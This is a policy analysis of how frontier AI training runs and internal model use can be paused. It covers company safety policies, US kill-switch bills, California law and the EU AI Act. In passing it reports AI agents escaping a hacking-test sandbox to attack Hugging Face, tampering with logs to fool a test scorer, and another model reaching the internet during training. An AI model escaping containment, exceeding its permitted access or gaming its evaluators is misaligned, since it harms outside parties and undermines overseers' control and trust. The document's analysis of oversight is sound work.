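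Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, removed the automatic pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now publishes safety goals and regular risk reports instead. In April, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic can still pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it.

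Anthropic said the rewrite was meant to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It dropped the pause mainly because of competition, reasoning that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace and the careful one has less influence over what happens next.

The old thresholds had also become hard to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic acknowledged that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. A pause triggered by a capability depends on tests that can detect that capability, and in 2024 the company had admitted that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.

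Critics regard the change as a broken promise, and at least one says Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the old policy as binding. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi reports an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, who listed the change among several reasons to doubt the company's commitment to safety. Calvin also objected that a separate policy Anthropic wrote for legal compliance has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei responded with examples of Anthropic's costly decisions, including delaying the release of Mythos.

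Those examples show that Anthropic sometimes holds back when it isn't required to, as it did when it postponed its next pretraining run. But a promise matters most when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic's halts so far have lasted weeks. The company is probably right that it would struggle to keep a promise to stop for a year while its rivals continued. It could still have kept a smaller promise, such as pausing for a month and explaining publicly why it was resuming.

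In April, version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. The reviewers can criticise Anthropic's reasoning, but a review doesn't give them the power to stop a run. Anthropic issued four versions of the policy in the three months to late May, so anyone relying on a particular clause has to check that it is still there.

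### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has moved in the other direction with its August rule, which expects staff to pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. The rule depends on what a model does, so staff can apply it without first settling how capable the model is.

OpenAI describes the pause as an expectation under its "current implementation", which it can change. Forlini writes that the procedures call for an immediate pause, which makes the rule sound firmer than it is. The pause also applies only to the activity in question, such as one training run.

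OpenAI separately aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. If the alert and the staff decision each take the full half hour, the model could keep running for an hour. That is quick enough for some incidents. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face break-in through its new monitors, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The attack came more than a day later, so staff could have taken the full half hour to decide and still stopped it.

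In September, another model reached the internet during training. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. These times don't include the decision to stop the run. A response that took an hour would be too slow if a model could do damage in seconds, for example by publishing confidential files. To prevent such damage, the developer needs controls that block the action itself.

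### Safety cases for training

The 30-minute rule applies after something has gone wrong. In September OpenAI proposed using a safety case as a check before a run continues. A safety case is a structured argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The developer has to set out each claim and the evidence for it, so that a reviewer can look for gaps.

Suppose a developer wants to continue an RL run in which a model practises hacking. The developer's main claim might be that the run won't harm anyone outside the company. It could support this by arguing that the sandbox keeps the model offline, that monitors would detect an escape and that the training tasks don't reward cheating. The evidence might include attempts by other models to break out of the sandbox. If one succeeded, the developer could no longer claim that the sandbox keeps the model offline, and would have to fix the sandbox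 or show that the other safeguards were enough.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier RL run continues. The company would like these documents to meet the standard of a full safety case, but calls this an aspiration. It thinks AI models will be harder to assess rigorously than aircraft or nuclear plants, because new behaviour can emerge with each advance in capability.

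OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had gone further, introducing safety cases and requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI accepts that these requirements slow its releases. But it both writes the safety cases and decides whether they are good enough, whereas in aviation or nuclear power an outside regulator can refuse permission.

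Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, similarly breaks its case about misaligned models into eight claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide from testers. Another is only that the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from a model with a serious, undetected misalignment. This candour is useful, but a safety case can lead to a halt only if the company has decided how likely such claims must be for work to continue.

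OpenAI hasn't yet combined these rules in one document. In May 2026 it published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. In August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework still seems to be the latest. Until OpenAI publishes a new one, the 30-minute rule and the safety cases are set out in blog posts rather than in the framework.

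### Reviews before staff use a model

Developers can also halt a model when it moves from training to internal use. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal deployment, and another before release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it isn't yet sure how the model will behave. Once staff use the model for practical work, it has more access, so its alignment matters more. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a board committee of OpenAI's parent foundation oversees them.

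Google DeepMind's policy also requires an internal body to approve a safety case before large-scale internal use, but only for models that reach a threshold for speeding up AI research. A model that is dangerous because it could help make weapons would need this approval only before external release.

A developer needs more than a single review at the start, because Anthropic's 24-hour check on Mythos Preview and OpenAI's tests of its long-horizon model both missed behaviour that appeared once staff were using the models. It should expand access in steps and be as willing to withdraw the model after a month as on the first day.

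Amodei wants to make such reviews compulsory. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that his November proposals would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could block either step if they found the risk unacceptable. Amodei argues that voluntary commitments are not enough, since one company that ignores them could put the public at risk.

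### Halting together

If developers are reluctant to stop alone, they could agree to stop together. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing. When tests find a dangerous ability in one developer's model, that developer pauses certain work and the others are notified and pause related work. They resume once they have adequate safeguards. The scheme has four versions:

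- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions.
- Developers all use the same auditor, who tests their models and can require a pause.
- The law requires developers to test their models and to pause if they find dangerous abilities.

An agreement or a shared auditor could bind developers by contract, while the last version would bind even those that didn't want to take part. The pauses in 2026 were closest to the first version, but each company acted alone. OpenAI complains about this problem. InfoCom reports that the company put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing, without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

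In September 2026 Amodei called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators could make coordination easier, because they would give each company some independent evidence that its rivals had stopped.

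On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far. Transluce will spend six weeks examining alignment tests, but can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

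This access to unreleased models is valuable, but it falls short of an employee's. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. Apollo can't publish findings based on those conversations unless OpenAI confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, so they might never learn of an ignored 30-minute alert. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed, and who may have a grievance, object to these limits and see the arrangement as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

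OpenAI also presents the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. President Trump signed the accord on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

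The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Neither those measures nor the September pledges oblige a company to halt a run. The embedded assessors can report a danger but can't order OpenAI to stop. No group of developers is known to have signed a pausing agreement, and for now the closest thing to a duty in any of these arrangements is a commitment a company sets for itself.

At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable models may become. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each limit. For the first limit, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the models. InfoCom notes that the proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

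OpenAI suggests basing the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, which falls to 3 if the probability rises to one in three. Pachocki acknowledges that developers' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while making its model much more capable through RL or longer inference, so the other tests would have to detect most of that improvement.

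## Does American law reach training runs and internal use?

American law affects both training runs and internal use, but no law in force seems to give officials clear power to stop a training run. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and follow them. In June 2026 the federal government used export controls to cut off access to two of Anthropic's models. Most bills before Congress would apply only once a company sells or releases a model.

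The table compares the main laws and proposals.

| Law or proposal | Does it apply to training? | Does it apply to internal use? | Must the developer be able to halt? | Can officials order a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, in force) | Where the developer's plan covers it | Where the developer's plan covers it | Only if the plan promises it | No |
| Export controls (federal, in force) | Not in the June order | Apparently, for foreign staff | No | They can bar foreign nationals from a model |
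| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill) | Not by name | Arguably | Yes | Yes, after an incident |
| American AI Security Act (House bill) | Developers must share information about it | Apparently not | No | They can hold up a release |
| California's November recommendations | Yes | Yes, for AI that builds AI | Yes | Yes, in an emergency |

Congress has passed very little on AI. In June, the *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list by the law firm Steptoe, included only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images posted without consent.

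### What California requires

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to maintain the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face had all criticised it, and one complaint was that its requirements were technically infeasible, according to Jackson's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (2025).

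That complaint is strong when other people hold copies of the weights, but weak for a training run, which developers stop and restart all the time. How much a shutdown clause helps before release depends on whether "shutdown" includes ending a training run and whether the developer must have the capability before training begins. If the duty starts at release, the developer can wait until then to build the shutdown capability.

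After the veto, an expert report for the state supported protecting whistleblowers but did not mention a kill switch. The law that followed, SB 53, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches specified high-risk situations, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

The most important part of SB 53 for halts is the duty of developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a developer promises in its framework to pause training under certain conditions, breaking that promise may also break the law. This could make some promises enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin has objected that Anthropic's compliance policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment, which suggests how little such a document can contain.

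Developers also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. OpenAI expects its own staff to decide within 30 minutes whether to pause, so a report filed 15 days later could inform only later decisions to pause. According to a California State Assembly analysis of a July 2025 draft of the bill, the attorney general would enforce it through civil penalties.

In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. If an assessor found good evidence for a halt, someone else would have to act on it. Assessors also depend on the companies for work. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt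 dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

California currently has no authority to order an immediate shutdown, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state can sue after harm has occurred. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. A large award might make developers more willing to halt early, but it would come long after the run had ended.

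New York's RAISE Act also relies mainly on safety plans and incident reports, and Illinois has passed its own frontier AI law, SB 315. Developers may face several sets of state rules, and Congress is debating whether to replace them. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would as introduced stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That list doesn't include state shutdown powers, but a state would find it hard to use such a power without incident reports.

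### The export order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Because Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of every user, it switched both models off for everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by Alan Rozenshtein.

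The legal basis was export control law, which restricts the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. *The Captured Exception*, a critical blog post by harmoniousdiscourse, describes the order as a one-page letter from the Secretary of Commerce to Anthropic's chief executive. It required an individual export licence before any foreign national could have access. Anthropic released updated versions of both models in November, so the suspension did not end the product line.

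According to the same post, the order covered Anthropic's own non-citizen engineers in California. A blog post is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible because American export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export. The claim also fits the AI Futures post's account that the controls may have delayed internal use but did not delay development.

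If the claim is right, this is a rare case of an American official restricting a developer's internal use of a model. The restriction would still not have halted the work, because American staff could have kept using the models, training their successors and running as many automated agents as they liked. Commerce might be able to apply the same rule to a model that no customer has seen, since the licence depends on the technology and the person's nationality. That would remove foreign researchers from the project but would not stop it.

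Rozenshtein mainly objects that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it. Developers can't prepare for an order if they don't know what will trigger it.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The AI Kill Switch Act would supply some of the missing rules. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. It would require some developers to be able to shut down their systems, and it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency.

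The bill applies to AI systems developed with computing that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. At $3 an hour each, 100,000 processors would reach that threshold in about two weeks. A new run might therefore fall below it at first, and a developer could argue that a half-trained model isn't yet a "developed" system.

The company must also operate such technology, offer it to third parties through an interface or hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A company that trained models only for its own use would be exempt, no matter how capable those models were.

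It isn't clear whether the revenue test applies to each model separately or to all of a company's covered models together. If it applies to each model, a model released in June 2026 would have earned nothing in 2025, so the bill could not cover it until 2027. That reading would exclude most of the models that matter, since Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models only a few months old.

On the broader reading, a company qualifies through its existing products, and the duties then apply to every system it has above the cost threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives text includes the condition of being offered to third parties in its definition of a covered company but not in its definition of covered technology, so an unreleased model could count. Broadband Breakfast, however, describes the covered systems as those offered to third parties.

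A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut down the technology.

The bill does not mention training. The ability to stop inference would still cover much of reinforcement learning, but pretraining could continue unless "shut down", which the bill does not define, includes ending a training run. The rest of the list is about running a model and controlling who uses it, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of finished systems.

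When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary must consider milder measures, such as slowing inference, reducing the computing power allocated to a system, disabling one capability or switching to an earlier version. Reducing computing power could slow a system's training. Switching to an earlier version would help if the developer had to withdraw a model from its own staff.

The Secretary can order a halt only after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident "has occurred", so a frightening test result would not be enough. But the order can require any proportionate action, which "may include" the four abilities. This might allow the Secretary to stop a training run, although the developer would have no duty to prepare for such an order.

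The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

The maximum penalty for defying an order is $20 million a day, about three to four times the cost of leaving 100,000 processors idle, so a developer would usually do better to stop the run. The penalty is a weaker deterrent when an order covers a company's main products, since it is about 11% of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter. The maximum fine would therefore be most effective at enforcing halts before release, though the bill hardly mentions them.

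### Would the bill have covered the July break-in?

The bill defines a covered incident as one that occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test, and OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible.

The break-in could be excluded because the models were taking part in a structured test, their instructions encouraged advanced hacking, and the attack was an attempt to do well in that test. The bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the phrase covers everything the models did before the test ended.

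The argument for including the incident is that the attack happened outside the sandbox and so was not part of the test. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's servers were not, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. The exclusion probably exists so that developers can provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without treating every result as an emergency, and that purpose doesn't extend to an attack on another company.

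The second reading is more convincing, but the bill's history doesn't settle which is correct. The posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, according to Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). Lieu and Moran later cited the break-in as an example of the risks they wanted to address, but the drafters can't have had it in mind when they wrote the exclusion.

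The break-in would also have to match one of four kinds of incident. OpenAI has not reported that a model resisted a shutdown, and no one has reported ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The agents tampered with logs, but they did so to fool the test's scorer, which may not count as hiding from a monitor.

That leaves loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal its developer did not intend. The bill's examples include a system changing its safety restrictions without permission, which fits breaking out of a sandbox better. Under the definition alone, OpenAI might reply that it had told the models to hack and that only the target was wrong.

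The Secretary could not remove the uncertainty alone. The bill lets the Secretary revise the definitions of covered companies and covered technology each year, so a rule could explicitly include unreleased models. It does not let the Secretary revise the definition of a covered incident in the same way. Congress could fix the problem by stating that the exclusion ends once a model affects systems outside the test.

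The bill would cover other incidents more easily. In September an OpenAI model reached the internet during training, and the long-horizon model posted to GitHub while doing research for the company. Neither model was being tested at the time, unless a court treated training tasks as structured testing. If the bill applies to unreleased models, it may therefore cover misbehaviour in internal use more clearly than in safety tests.

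Even so, an order in July would probably have come too late to matter. OpenAI would have had 15 days after learning of the incident to report it, and it had stopped the tests and locked down the weights well before that deadline.

### Objections to a federal kill switch

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he also warns that companies might do no more than meet the minimum standard and that American developers could fall behind Chinese ones. He adds that officials could abuse control over a technology people use to communicate.

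He is probably right about speed, but the duty to maintain a shutdown capability would apply all the time, and the company could use that capability without waiting for an order. MacKenzie reports in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* that his group endorsed the bill as a commonsense safeguard to keep people in control. For unreleased models, maintaining the capability would probably do little harm to competitiveness, because developers already have most of the tools they need to stop a run. Obeying a long shutdown order would do much more harm.

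The risk of abuse is harder to dismiss. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials would not have direct access to developers' servers and that the company would carry out any order itself. No official could therefore switch off a model secretly, but the company would still have to comply before a court had reviewed the decision. Officials can already force a shutdown in practice, though, as the June export order shows. The bill would at least tie its new power to a specific incident, require a proportionate response and make the Secretary report to Congress.

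Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 specifies who would use one. It is less precise about when, because its definition of loss of control includes disobeying an instruction in any "high-stakes context". It also doesn't define "shut down", so it is unclear what an order would cover.

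A rival Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, leaves the decision to the company. As Kennedy describes it, the bill would require a kill switch in an advanced model only if a company is going to sell the model in the United States. Kennedy tried to speed the bill through the Senate on 16 September, but Rand Paul blocked it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. His example shows that a stop requirement would be easier to write for unreleased models, because no doctor depends on them yet.

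H.R. 9917 was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Otherwise, someone would have to reintroduce it. He may have a better chance of passing it next year, when Democrats take control of both chambers and he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus.

### Proposals that start before release

Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in the House on 10 November. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release and to share information about training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before deploying the model.

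This goes further than the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June. That order set up voluntary reviews and stated that they do not authorise mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But unless the rules also restrict internal use, a developer could use the model during the 60 days to build a better one.

Lori Trahan, a co-author of the FRONTIER Act, is revising it so that developers would have to disclose any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop further AI largely without people, and let auditors examine it (Politico, cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). This would bring one of the most important kinds of internal use under federal law, though it would not necessarily require developers to stop.

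California may go further. In November a panel convened by Newsom recommended that the state set safety standards for training, development and deployment, and have independent organisations check that developers meet them. Developers would have to demonstrate, rather than just say, that they can shut down their models. They would have 48 hours to report a critical incident instead of 15 days.

State officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. Unlike the Secretary under H.R. 9917, they would not have to wait for an incident. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. CalMatters describes the power as a backstop for when a company refuses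 to act.

The panel also wants the state to be able to cap the use of AI to build AI. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes the danger as a model designing its successor "without human input". A cap that applied only to work done without human input would miss most current use of AI to build AI, since people still supervise even the work that Claude leads at Anthropic. A limit on the computing used for automated research would be harder to avoid, and the panel recommends that developers disclose how much they use.

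None of these recommendations is binding, and legislators can't introduce bills based on them until 7 December. A proposed ballot initiative in California would create a commission to regulate frontier developers. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, the commission could issue emergency orders and, in limited circumstances, delay an expansion of a company's AI capabilities. If "expansion" included a new training run, the commission could delay its start.

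In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much broader halt. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban the development of AI far beyond human ability and temporarily pause advanced AI development in general. Under a legal pause, no American company would have to stop alone, but the law wouldn't bind developers abroad. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to acting on anticipated harm would still apply fully, although Congress would be passing a law in the ordinary way.

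The effect of such a pause would depend on whether "development" covered only new pretraining runs or also internal use and RL on existing models. If the pause left out internal use, companies could have their agents prepare for its end.

In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect Kennedy's bill, Sanders' proposal or a separate safety bill from Josh Hawley to advance. The November elections have changed who will decide, but Lau and colleagues think the states may still act before Congress does.

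## Do European and Chinese law exempt work done before release?

European and Chinese law mostly exempt work done before release. The European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development until a company first sells a model or puts it to use, and China's main rules on generative AI apply only to services for the public. But both also have some rules that apply before release. A company that sells a large model in Europe must manage the model's risks from the start of pretraining, and some internal use may count as putting the model on the market. In China, ethics committees review AI research and can stop a project. None of these rules expressly lets a government department order a developer to stop a training run.

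### What the AI Act leaves out

The AI Act follows the pattern of European product safety law, under which most duties begin when a company supplies a product. Article 2, which AGORA reproduces in its archive of AI laws, contains two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts a model or system built and put to use for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts any research, testing or development done before a model or system goes on the market or into service.

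A university that builds a model purely for research can keep using it without having to follow the EU AI Act. A company developing a commercial model is exempt only until it sells the model or puts it into service.

The legislators gave their reasons in a recital, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret a European law but can't override its articles. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25*, they wanted to support innovation, respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research and development. They still expected researchers to follow recognised ethical standards and other European law.

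The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This limit seems to concern planned trials outside the laboratory, so it probably wouldn't apply to a test from which models escape, as OpenAI's models did in July.

The legislators took the same approach when they amended the Act in 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) bans companies from selling or putting into service AI systems intended to make intimate images of people without their consent, but it does not stop them from developing image generation.

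### Which research is scientific?

A frontier developer would struggle to claim the research exemption in Article 2(6) for a model it plans to sell, because research would not be the model's only purpose. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a model that a company builds only to carry out AI research. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis from Apollo Research, that Recital 25 treats "product-oriented" research separately from scientific research, but that the Act defines neither.

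Pistillo looks for a definition in REACH, the EU's chemicals law. Under REACH, scientific research uses less than a tonne of a substance a year in controlled conditions, while product research can take place in a full-scale factory. He suggests that scale and purpose could also separate scientific research from product research in AI. Training a small model to misbehave in order to study the fault would count as scientific research. Work on better RL methods or more efficient use of chips would count as product research.

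He concedes that the comparison has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on an enormous scale, and a basic discovery may later be used in a product. A developer could also cite the EU's data protection law, which describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work.

It is uncertain whether Article 2(6) would exempt the July model. OpenAI might claim the exemption because it never meant to release the model. But the model was built on a commercial scale, and OpenAI could presumably use what it learned in later products. Under Pistillo's test, the model would probably not qualify.

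### Does use by staff end the exemption?

The exemption for development ends when a company puts an AI system into service, which under Article 3(11) includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". An AI system is a model together with the software and tools that let it do things. If a company gives staff in its Dublin office an AI agent, it has arguably put a system into service, even if no customer ever sees the agent.

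Pistillo gives other arguments that the Act covers internal use. The Act applies to anyone in the EU who uses an AI system under their own authority, which could include a developer's European staff. It also applies to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output.

However, the duties that matter most here apply to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Article 2 applies these duties when a company places a model on the market, and has no provision for putting a model into service. The rules for AI systems are strictest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so they would place only light requirements on an internal coding agent.

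Recital 97 narrows this gap by treating a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Pistillo argues that this covers most internal use, since staff need tools and software to get much out of a model. He adds that if internal models were excluded, the Act would oddly cover less capable specialised systems but not the most powerful ones.

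But the same recital exempts a company that uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exemption only in a footnote, although it is a serious problem for his argument. If putting any internal system into service brought its model fully under the Act, the exemption would cover little.

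The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential for a product or service, or affects the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

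A model that monitors customers' requests for signs of misuse would probably meet this test. A model that writes much of a product's code might too, although a company with a good fallback could argue that its newest model is useful but not essential. It would be harder to show that a current product depends on a model that only helps researchers build its successor. Yet this kind of internal use worries Stix and colleagues most, and the EU's Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

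### When does a model's life begin?

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of its large pretraining run. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks throughout that lifecycle, with more thorough checks before important decisions.

This is hard to reconcile with the exemption for development. Apollo Research, in its summary of Pistillo's analysis, says the Act does not cover pretraining or any post-training before deployment. Pistillo himself thinks the exemption may cover only some of this work.

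One reading is that the duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, but that the company must then be able to show it managed the risks from the start. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act supports this, because it says the duties for models apply once they are on the market. Under this reading, a developer that abandoned a training run would never have to show that it had managed the risks.

The guidelines suggest that some duties start before release. A developer is expected to comply as soon as its model meets the conditions for systemic risk, which could be partway through training, and it may have to notify the Commission even earlier. If this reading is right, the exemption only partly protects the largest training runs.

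The Commission also treats everything a developer makes from one pretraining run as the same model. If Kourabi and Patel are right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT‑5 series on GPT‑4o, the Commission might regard them all as one model. OpenAI would then have done the RL for GPT‑5 on a model that was already on the market, so Article 2(8) would not have covered that training. The exemption may therefore protect a new pretraining run better than further RL on an existing base model.

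The Code of Practice goes further than the Act. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. As Pistillo explains, those that sign agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks to be acceptable. They have therefore promised to stop a training run if they find an unacceptable risk partway through. This is the closest thing in the European rules to a requirement to stop training, but the developer still decides which risks are acceptable.

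### What can the Commission order?

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it ask a developer for documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, either to check compliance when that information isn't enough or to investigate a systemic risk.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, an official copy of the amended text, lists what the Commission can then ask of a developer. It can ask the developer to comply with its duties on matters such as documentation and copyright. If an evaluation has raised serious and well-supported concern about a systemic risk across the EU, the Commission can ask for measures to reduce that risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it.

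These requests are effectively binding, because Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer that ignores them. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

Article 93 does not mention stopping a training run. Under the Act, withdrawing a system means preventing its supply, which does not necessarily end its use by the developer's own staff. Recalling a system can include disabling its use, and this might cover use by staff if they count as users under the Act.

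The Commission could argue that a pause in training is a measure to reduce risk, since Article 93 does not list the measures the Commission may request. But it would first have to evaluate a model that might still be changing. The developer could also object that it isn't yet a "provider" of the model, because the Act defines a provider as a company that places a model on the market. This objection isn't decisive, since providers are also expected under the Act to notify the Commission before they finish training.

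Even a valid request might come too late. A recital published by Springlex gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks, which normally allows a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. The authority can act sooner in an emergency. By comparison, OpenAI expects its own staff to decide within 30 minutes.

Article 93 may be more useful for making a voluntary pause binding. During formal talks with the Commission, a developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding. If a developer offered to keep a training run paused until it had repaired its sandboxes, the Commission could hold it to that promise. This would address one weakness of the 2026 pauses, which each company could end whenever it chose.

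### Testing the powers on three models

Suppose a company is pretraining a new model in California and plans to sell it in Europe. Article 2(8) appears to exempt the training, so the Commission has no clear power to stop it. The Commission could still keep the finished model off the European market, which gives the company a reason to deal with any danger before release. If the company were doing more reinforcement learning on a base model it already sold in Europe, the Commission would have a stronger case for asking it to reduce the risks immediately.

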